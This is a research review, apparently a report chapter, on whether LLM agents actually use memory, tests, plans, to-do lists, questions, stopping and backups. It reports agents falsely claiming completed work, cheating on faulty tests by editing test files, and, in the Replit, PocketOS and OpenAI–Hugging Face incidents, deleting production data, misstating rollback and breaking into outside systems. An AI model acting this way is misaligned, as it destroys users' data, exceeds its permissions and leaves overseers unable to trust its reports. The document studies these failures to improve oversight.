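This is the closest either study comes to testing automatic memory against memory that the agent must call. Hooks beat DSH by 2.1 points on the personal apps and by 0.9 points on the linked tasks, and finished sooner on both. The differences are small and reported without margins of error. If agents failed mainly because they forgot to call their memory, Hooks should have beaten Foresight, but Foresight scored higher on both sets of tasks.

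Hooks also depends on a person or model foreseeing when a memory will matter. For example, the agent won't receive a memory about deployments if the memory's test doesn't match an unusual deployment command. Using both modes together raised the score on the personal apps to 46.1%.

Zhuang and colleagues also tested more directly whether agents look things up too rarely. They kept Mem0 and DSH on their own storage and made the harness run an extra search whenever an action needed personal information. Mem0's score rose from 29.5% to 35.3%, and DSH's from 36.5% to 39.1%, so the agents had been missing information that was already in storage. But the extra searches roughly doubled the memory text and increased the time per task by 82% for Mem0 and 92% for DSH. DSH took more than two extra minutes per task to gain 2.6 percentage points, and some users would reasonably decide that the gain isn't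 worth the wait.

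## When agents comply and results do not improve

An agent can follow an instruction to write tests, make a plan or keep a to-do list without doing better work. Sometimes the tool use is an empty ritual, which satisfies the instruction but has no effect on later actions or results. Three tests can help to identify one:

- Use of the tool rises while results stay the same.
- The record repeats what the agent has already written.
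- Changing or deleting the record does not change the agent's next action.

None of this evidence is conclusive alone. Results can stay flat because a tool helps on some tasks and hurts on others, or because the experiment is too small to detect a gain. A note that repeats earlier text, as many scratchpad entries did, becomes useful if the harness later removes the original text. Changing the record is the most direct test of whether the agent uses it, but an agent with a correct plan may take the right next step without consulting the plan, because the latest result already makes that step obvious.

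### More test files, the same number of fixed bugs

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analyzed 5,000 attempts to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The harness gave agents only a shell. It recommended testing edge cases but left the agents to decide whether and how to do so. In the first 3,000 runs, six models each attempted the same 500 bugs:

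| Model | Runs with a new test file | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote a test file only 2.4% of the time, yet it fixed more bugs than Kimi K2 Thinking, which almost always wrote one. The models differ in many other ways, so the tests may have little to do with the gap. GPT-5.2 may also have checked its work far more often than that, because the count covers only new Python files with names like `test_parser.py` and leaves out the project's existing tests and short checks typed into the shell.

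In runs with test files, agents ran those files an average of 6.45 times on bugs they failed to fix and 4.82 times on bugs they fixed. The difference is probably because hard bugs take more attempts, so it doesn't show whether running tests helps agents fix bugs.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran four of the models again with different instructions. They asked the two that had written the fewest test files to write at least one, and told two that had written many to write none.

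| Model | New instruction | Runs that changed as asked | Bugs fixed, before and after | 95% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 points |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 points |

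GPT-5.2 complied almost completely and wrote 19.8% more output, but it fixed the same total number of bugs. The 27 bugs it newly fixed were offset by 27 that it had fixed before and now missed. Without the test files, Kimi K2 Thinking read 49.0% fewer input tokens and DeepSeek read 32.9% fewer.

### Why the tests may still be useful

These experiments were too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. If *b* bugs go from unsolved to solved, *c* go the other way, and *n* is the total, then the standard error of the change in the success rate is about

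√(*b* + *c*) / *n*

when *b* and *c* are similar. For GPT-5.2 this is √54 / 500, or about 1.5 points. If writing tests really raised its success rate by 2 points, an experiment of this size would miss the gain about three times in four. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would have needed about 2,100 bugs.

The results for the models that stopped writing tests are even less able to rule out a real effect. Kimi K2 Thinking's interval runs from 32 fewer bugs fixed to 6 more. The model also still wrote test files in about 30% of runs, which would make any harm from stopping look smaller.

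DeepSeek did noticeably worse on the 373 bugs where it stopped writing test files, losing 49 fixes and gaining 28. Part of that loss may come from how these bugs were selected. In the original runs, DeepSeek fixed only 23 of the 58 bugs for which it wrote no test file, perhaps because some of those runs went wrong early. A repeat attempt would tend to do better on those 58 bugs and worse on the others, whatever the instructions.

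It is also doubtful that writing tests helped GPT-5.2 on 27 bugs and hurt it on another 27. Each instruction had only one run per bug, and agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison. GPT-5 mini fixed 34 bugs without a written plan that it had not fixed with a plan, but only 4 of these differences held up across repeated runs.

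The test files also look like a ritual at first. All five models that wrote enough of them to study used more print statements than assertions. Opus 4.5's files averaged 20 prints and 5 assertions per fixed bug. An assertion such as `assert total == 12` stops the program with an error if the total is wrong, while `print(total)` only displays it.

But an agent that does not yet understand a bug may not know what total to expect, so it can't write the assertion. Printing the value can help it find where the calculation goes wrong. Between 70% and 78% of the prints displayed concrete values, such as a function's result. The agents also wrote test files throughout the repair. Opus 4.5 typically wrote its first about a third of the way through a run and its last about three-quarters of the way through. Both patterns suggest that the agents were inspecting the program rather than adding a token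 test at the end.

A print statement is a weak test because it can't fail. If the agent prints a wrong total and carries on, the log still contains a test that ran without an error. Chen and colleagues leave to future work the question of which outputs change an agent's next edit.

### Claude Code's to-do list

Anthropic no longer offers Claude Code's to-do list to newer models by default. In September 2025, the software automatically created a list for any complex task with at least three distinct actions, according to Anthropic's documentation page *todo tracking*. A January 2026 release added a task system that could track which items depended on others, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.16*. From version 2.1.142, separate commands for creating, reading, updating and listing tasks replaced `TodoWrite`, according to Anthropic's *Todo リスト*.

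The current version of Anthropic's *todo tracking* lists Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as the last models to get these tools by default. For newer models, Anthropic recommends turning the tools on only if an application reads the calls to log the agent's activity or show its progress. A list that doesn't help the agent can therefore still help a user notice a wrong step and intervene, as long as the items marked as done are done.

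Even a model that still gets the to-do list by default may do better without it. *CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) tested Haiku 4.5 with and without a similar to-do tool on 40 logic and scheduling problems, with three attempts at each. On the 20 easy problems, the agent succeeded in 60 of 60 attempts with the tool and 59 without it, but with the tool it used almost three times as many tokens and took twice as long. On the 20 hard problems, it succeeded in 45 of 60 attempts with the tool and 52 without it.

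That fall is weaker evidence of harm than it looks. The agent lost 11 successes and gained 4, and 9 of the losses came from three problems that it went from always solving to always failing. Szeider suggests that keeping the list sometimes distracted the agent. That explanation doesn't fit one of the three problems, a basketball schedule, on which the agent used only a quarter as many tokens with the list as without it. It may have finished its list and stopped before it had a valid schedule.

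### Plans that agents write but do not follow

A plan is easier to test than a to-do list, because researchers can compare its steps with what the agent did. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote plans and then worked in an ordinary loop with the plan in context. A program checked whether the agent carried out every step in order, allowing other actions in between. Agents did this in only 12% to 45% of runs on household tasks, bug fixes and one of two sets of web tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark.

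Agents followed longer plans less often, partly because one missed step is enough to break a plan and longer plans have more steps to miss. On the household tasks, agents followed about 41% of plans with four or five steps. If they had been as likely to follow each step in longer plans, they would have followed about 28% of plans with six or seven steps, but they followed only 12%. On the web tasks, the same calculation predicts 19%, and agents followed 21%. Agents therefore became less likely to follow each step only on the household tasks, though the tasks with longer plans may also have been harder.

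The checking program is only a rough guide to whether an agent followed its plan. Its agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges agreed with each other at only 0.35, so people also find this hard to decide.

Writing the plan made little difference to results. Across three models and four benchmarks, the success rate rose in six cases and fell in six. The researchers also built harnesses that enforced the plan, by controlling which step the agent worked on. The results for DeepSeek V4 Flash show that the form of the plan mattered more than whether the agent had to follow it:

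| Benchmark | No plan | Plan the agent may ignore | Fixed plan, enforced | Plan revised after each step, enforced | Sub-goals given to separate workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs) | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% |
| WebArena (websites) | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% |

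On WebArena, the agent scored about 10 points lower when it had to follow a fixed plan than when it could ignore one. An agent that departs from its plan may therefore be correcting it. Oota and colleagues emphasize a larger gain, from 48% to 92% on the household tasks, but the harness in that test carried out several plans and kept the best result, so some of the gain comes from extra attempts.

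How good a plan looks is also a poor guide to whether the agent will succeed. On the household tasks, a model acting as judge gave 2.84 out of 3 to the DeepSeek plans that the agent could ignore, but the agent succeeded only 48% of the time with them. The plans that led to the 92% success rate scored lower, at 2.53.

Agents also depart from plans that someone else wrote. Liu and colleagues studied a four-phase plan for fixing bugs: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch it and validate the patch. They scored compliance as

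(coverage × order × focus)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the phases the agent performed, order is the share it performed in the right sequence, and focus falls if it adds phases of its own. An agent that only finds and patches the bug gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for focus, which gives an overall score of 0.63.

The plan was useful even when compliance was low. Removing it lowered the success rate of all four models, with a large drop for DeepSeek-R1, which had followed it least. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs but followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which seems a sensible way to save effort.

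Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates for all the models, but it clearly improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers think the reminders kept agents from drifting into irrelevant work, such as exploring unrelated folders, which the compliance score may not capture.

Agents can also restate a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) found that in a poker simulation, about a third of Claude Haiku's interpretable errors contradicted a rule it had just restated, even though it had estimated the inputs correctly. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, so it was capable of following the rule more often.

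### Changing or deleting the record

In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) replayed the same run with and without the plan and measured how much the model's internal state differed just before each action, with 0 meaning no difference. In Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. The plan may have mattered for longer than this suggests, because the agent's later reasoning repeated parts of it, and that reasoning stayed in the run even when the plan was removed. In a small test with Qwen3, the difference grew over the run.

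In another test, the harness deleted most of the history. The agent completed 56.7% of household tasks with the full history, 22.0% when the harness kept only the standing instructions and the four latest messages, and 20.7% when it also kept the plan. Keeping the plan did not help, but the agent had lost its earlier observations, such as where it had seen an object, and might have used the plan if it still had them.

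In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed what agents had saved from earlier tasks. Performance usually fell sharply when they altered full logs of successful runs, but barely changed when they corrupted short summaries of lessons learned. On WebArena, one agent that received only summaries did worse without them, but replacing them with unrelated advice or strings of symbols made little difference. The agent seems to have benefited from having some text in that position, much as the irrelevant sentence helped in the budget experiment by Nabi and colleagues.

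The researchers give three reasons why agents neglect summaries: many are too vague to guide an action, the models give more weight to the current run, and some tasks need no saved experience. Neglect is sensible only in the last case, and better summaries might fix the first.

An agent may also be right to ignore a changed record. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a checklist or trace before making a single decision, then edited it so that it implied a different decision. When Qwen3-235B traced a short program and predicted its output, the prediction matched the trace 74% of the time. After the researchers changed one value in the trace, the prediction matched the edited trace only 17% of the time. The model could still see the program, so it may have worked out the real output and disregarded the false trace.

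That cannot explain all of the results, because models were generally less likely to follow edits that corrected mistakes than edits that introduced them. The problem mostly disappeared when the model passed its checklist to a program that calculated the decision. A completion gate that checks a to-do list for open items would work the same way.

### Following a record too closely

In other cases, models depend on a record so much that a bad one ruins the result. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* is about mathematics problems for which a model first writes a "preplan", a short analysis of what the problem asks. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) reports accuracy by majority vote over 16 answers:

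| Preplan | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 97.2% | 84.8% |
| A placeholder with no content | 94.2% | 80.2% |
| One from a different problem | 46.8% | 27.8% |

These models clearly used the preplan, as the test of changing the record showed. But a correct preplan raised scores by only 3 to 5 points over a placeholder, while a wrong one lowered them by about 50 points or more. A record's influence on a model is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps.

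A coding agent can also follow a sound plan and still fail. On some of the bugs that Liu and colleagues examined, the plan told the agent to reproduce the fault before patching it, but the agent wrote an incorrect test and then repeatedly patched the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, although it may have seen the solution in training.

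Saved summaries can also mislead an agent. Zhao and colleagues looked at web tasks that agents completed without summaries but failed with them. Sometimes the agent followed advice about a page layout that no longer matched the page. In other cases it assumed an item existed because a summary implied it, and stopped before checking. Telling the agent to follow the record more strictly helped when the poker agent ignored a correct rule, but it would make these failures worse.

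### Work marked as done that is not done

When an agent marks a task complete without doing the work, anyone who trusts the record will not go back to it. An agent's final report can mislead in the same way. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents were also more likely to miss planted defects in the runs with false claims than in runs where they opened every file.

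Many false claims come from agents that did real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies about 340 false claims, of which 110 overstate how much of the task the agent finished. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code to the wrong branch and reported that it was done. The change the user had requested never arrived, and the tests, though genuine, could not detect the mistake.

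Asking the agent to go through its list again may not help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were complete, but when the developer tried the feature, it failed because a database column was missing.

Agents' admissions that work is incomplete seem more reliable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared the final reports of agents that build other agents with the logs of their work. The logs contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. In one, Qwen3.6 said that every citation from its research agent worked, one round after an evaluator had found no matching citations. The logs contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With so few reports, however, the true rate of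 false admissions could be as high as 13%.

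## Asking, stopping, backing up and undoing

Most benchmarks give an agent no credit for making a backup, asking a question or stopping before it does damage. They supply complete instructions and score whether the agent finished the task. Even when a detail is missing, an agent that guesses it correctly scores the same as one that asks, and the score often leaves out the user's losses. To detect neglect of safety tools, researchers have to build tasks that call for those tools, and they have to score more than whether the agent finished.

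### Permission to stop

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. Each request is harmless but leaves out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access, and the agent could easily give it to the wrong person.

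The researchers compared three prompts. The first did not mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit at any time if it wanted to. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another model then rated each run's safety from 0 to 3. Five of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Quit when allowed | Quit when required if unsure | Safety with each prompt |
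|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34% | 72% | 1.01 → 1.46 → 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 58% | 0.89 → 1.27 → 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 19% | 0.85 → 0.94 → 1.14 |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 12% | 1.78 → 1.75 → 2.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0% | 0.45 → 0.47 → 0.41 |

Across all 12 models, when agents were allowed to quit, they quit an average of 10% of tasks and safety rose by 0.17 points. When they were required to quit if unsure, they quit an average of 25% and safety rose by 0.40 points. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that permission alone does not overcome.

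They also report that the strict prompt lowered helpfulness by only 0.03 points, but that average includes open-weight models that hardly ever quit. For the six proprietary models the average loss was 0.10, and GPT-4o's score fell from 1.16 to 0.85. Every task was designed to be risky, so the experiment can't show how often the strict prompt would make agents abandon safe work. The loss of helpfulness on safe tasks could be large, because an agent can seldom rule out every negative consequence.

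An agent that rarely quits can still be relatively safe. GPT-5 hardly ever quit, yet even when the prompt didn't mention quitting, it was safer than nine of the other 11 models were with the strict prompt.

Agents also often fail to stop when a task is impossible. In an experiment by Luo, Wen and Wang, most of the 13 models stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have (cited in Gomez, 2026, *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*).

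### Asking the user

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask when they can't finish without an answer. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five details in each. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". A tool named `ask_human` supplied the detail if the agent's question was about it, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

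The researchers chose details that the agent could not find or guess, and a question cost only one call. Skipping a necessary question was therefore neglect, provided the agent could notice the gap. These are the results for the database tasks, where a task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeds:

| Model | Solved with all details given | Solved with the option to ask | Missing details resolved | Relevant questions |
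|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

No model solved more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask questions. These rates make agents look worse at asking than they are, because an agent fails a task if it leaves even one detail unresolved.

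The reasons for not asking differed between models. The GPT models mostly didn't detect that anything was missing and proceeded on a wrong assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 detected missing information more often, but in 45% of one class of failures it wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. A better description of the tool might help an agent that has detected a problem, but it probably won't help if the agent hasn't detected one.

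Telling agents to ask all their questions at the start would not solve the problem. When Opus 4.6 had only the written task and could not inspect the database, the share of details it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. The agent could see most of the gaps only after it had started work.

Encouraging agents to ask questions has had mixed effects. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, either in full or shortened by GPT-4o to remove details such as error messages. The mildest prompt told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it that asking was critical to success.

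| Model | Did not ask about a shortened report, mild → strong | Asked about a full report, mild → strong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% → 18% | 8% → 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% → 10% | 0% → 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% → 66% | 0% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% → 94% | 30% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% → 6% | 46% → 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds with the stronger prompt. Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything, so its higher uptake came more from following the instruction than from judging when to ask. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so the models may have asked some of the missed questions later.

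Qwen 3 Coder was able to ask questions but never did in this test. When a separate experiment required questions, it asked about six per bug, more than any other model. All six models fixed significantly more bugs when they had to ask questions than when they worked from the shortened report alone. Some of that gain came from learning which files to edit, which an agent could have found out for itself.

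Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in real use, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous requests, but cautions that some of Claude's questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

Claude Code most often stopped work to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval for an action. Claude Code's default settings already make the user approve each action, so the low share for approval is not worrying in itself.

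Training can also teach an agent to ask. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B a reward of 0.3 for each question about a missing detail, and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. If a question has a chance *p* of being relevant, asking it pays when

0.3*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) > 0

or when *p* is above 25%. The agent could therefore ask almost three useless questions for every useful one and still come out ahead, which some users would find annoying. In practice, a larger share of its questions were relevant after training, and it solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and the reverse. Unlike the accidental reward for superficial web searches at OpenAI, this reward depended on what the call achieved.

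### Reporting a broken task

Sometimes an agent can't complete a task honestly, for example when a faulty test rejects correct answers. Gomez studied whether agents would report the fault if they had a tool for doing so. Eight models attempted nine programming problems with faulty tests, five times in each condition. A run counted as cheating if the agent wrote in expected answers or edited the test files.

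| What the agent had | Runs with a report | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tool nor policy | – | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 16.4% | 15.0% |
| Written policy against cheating | – | 9.7% |
| Both | 26.4% | 5.3% |

Having both the tool and the policy did not detectably change the cost or the share of problems solved. The tool's effect is harder to isolate, because the prompts that introduced it also said that reporting was always better than gaming the tests. With both in place, all the remaining cheating came from two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more with either one alone than with neither.

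Some of the faults were hard to notice, so neglect explains only part of the low reporting rate. A fairer measure counts only the 275 runs in which the agent had the tool and correctly identified the fault in its visible reasoning. Gomez's counts imply that the agent filed a report in 80 of these, or 29%. In the other 195, it did not use the tool, although it may have mentioned the fault in its final answer.

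Gomez concludes that the tool redirects agents from cheating to reporting, because 152 of the 154 reports came from runs with no cheating. But three-quarters of runs had no cheating even without the tool, which weakens this evidence. Adding the tool alone produced 59 reports but only 31 fewer runs with cheating, so many of the reports probably came from agents that would not have cheated anyway. Those reports were still useful, because all but one of the 154 correctly described the fault.

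An earlier study by Gomez found a larger effect. In a simulated blackmail scenario, a reporting channel cut the rate of harmful actions across ten models from 38.73% to 1.21%.

### Backups and undo

Research on undo mostly concerns harnesses that save copies automatically, so it doesn't show how often agents would make a backup by choice. For example, *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system whose harness saves a checkpoint for each group of changes and whose separate "Undo Agent" reverses the changes if they make matters worse. POLAR's own method works out the recovery steps before a risky action, so that a person can inspect them before approving the action.

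Many agents are not given an undo tool in the first place. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that rollback is the rarest capability among the systems it covers. It counts 27 systems with some form of rollback, including some that can only correct their own stored facts. Fewer can reverse an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion.

Restoring a checkpoint can cause damage. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), an agent sends $500 to Bob and then crashes. The harness restores a checkpoint from before the payment, but the bank still has the first payment on record. The agent sends another $500 with a new reference number, and the bank accepts it as a separate payment.

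One remedy is to hold outgoing actions in a queue until the harness has checked them all. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Cordon that does this. The harness can instead try to offset an action afterward, but the offsetting action may also fail. When an action affects an outside service, checking it beforehand is therefore often more useful than having a copy of the agent's own files.

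### Approval before each action

A harness can make such a check compulsory. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for business software. A program compares every proposed action with the organization's rules, then allows it, blocks it or requires more information. The harness also records side effects that the software doesn't report. For instance, assigning equipment to Alice might change the equipment's priority, so that a later transfer breaks a rule.

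The ablation used only 20 test tasks and one model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The agent completed 15 tasks safely with the full harness (75%), 14 without the approval program (70%) and 8 without the record of hidden rules (40%). The one-task drop without the approval program could easily be chance. The seven-task drop without the record is less likely to be chance, and it makes sense because an approval program can only apply the rules to facts it has.

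The approval program also had few violations to prevent in this test. Without it, the agent could still read the written policy and the hidden rules, and it complied with the policy in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 19 for the full harness.

An earlier version of the harness, which had not yet learned any hidden rules, shows a clearer tradeoff. The researchers compared it with a plain agent on the same 20 tasks with four models:

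| Out of 80 runs | Plain agent | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with the policy | 53 | 73 |
| Completed the task | 40 | 34 |
| Did both | 23 | 28 |

The harness also cost 1.7 to 2.3 times as much to run. It tracked the state of the records and checked actions, so the approval program may not account for all of these changes. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rank the plain agent higher, even though it broke the rules in 27 runs, compared with 7 for the agent with the harness.

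### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the product. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent ignored a code freeze that Lemkin had declared and instructions not to proceed without human approval, and the software did not stop it.

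The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr, the website of Lemkin's company, reports that the agent had no access to the documentation on backups and rollback. The agent ignored the freeze, but if SaaStr is right, it lacked information about the rollback.

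Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* now describes automatic checkpoints that include connected databases, but an agent can still mislead the user about whether a backup exists.

Two other protections were missing, so Replit started separating development databases from live ones automatically and working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

The agent's statement that it "panicked" is poor evidence of why it deleted the data, because the model wrote that explanation afterwards in answer to questions. The Stack also notes that Lemkin did not publish the exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and doubts that a quickly built test project should be called production.

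### PocketOS and the missing undo

A second deletion happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the cloud provider.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access.

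Railway let users undo a deletion for 48 hours if they made it in the dashboard, but the agent used the API, where deletions took effect immediately. Railway's documentation warned of this. A Railway employee quoted the warning to another customer in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted on April 13. An agent that read the documentation first would have known that the deletion was permanent.

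The backups didn't help at first either. Information Age reported that PocketOS's founder did not know they were stored in the same volume, and that the latest other copy was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data and extended the 48-hour window to its programming interface.

According to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, the agent also had a written rule, which it quoted afterwards, never to run destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked. The rule as quoted was about Git commands, so it did not plainly cover deleting a cloud volume. But the agent could have asked before it acted, even without a special tool for asking.

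### An evaluation with no safe exit

Gomez describes an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents faced tasks that were impossible as configured. The agents had no tool for stopping. They looked for workarounds instead of reporting the faults, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's review listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among four patterns that contributed to the incident. It proposed training that rewards agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

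The agents continued the intrusion for days after they had the correct answer, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got it. If they had reported this belief, a person could have corrected it. But agents in Gomez's own experiment used the reporting tool in only a minority of runs, so giving the intruding agents one might not have been enough.

### Why incidents cannot give a rate

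We can't tell from these cases how often agents neglect safety tools. They became public because the damage was serious, and an agent that makes a backup, or skips one without consequence, rarely gets reported. We also don't know how many risky actions agents took in the same period.

Anthropic's study gives a partial idea of that number. Of 998,481 tool calls sampled from its public interface, about 8,000 (0.8%) appeared irreversible. But these include actions such as emailing a customer, and some may have been simulated. The study also didn't count how many of these actions went wrong, or how often the agent had asked or made a copy first.

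Counting entries in an incident database has the same problem, and the entries can be unreliable. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data. To estimate a rate, researchers would need logs of all the destructive actions agents took, including those that went well, and would have to check which safety tools each agent could have used beforehand.
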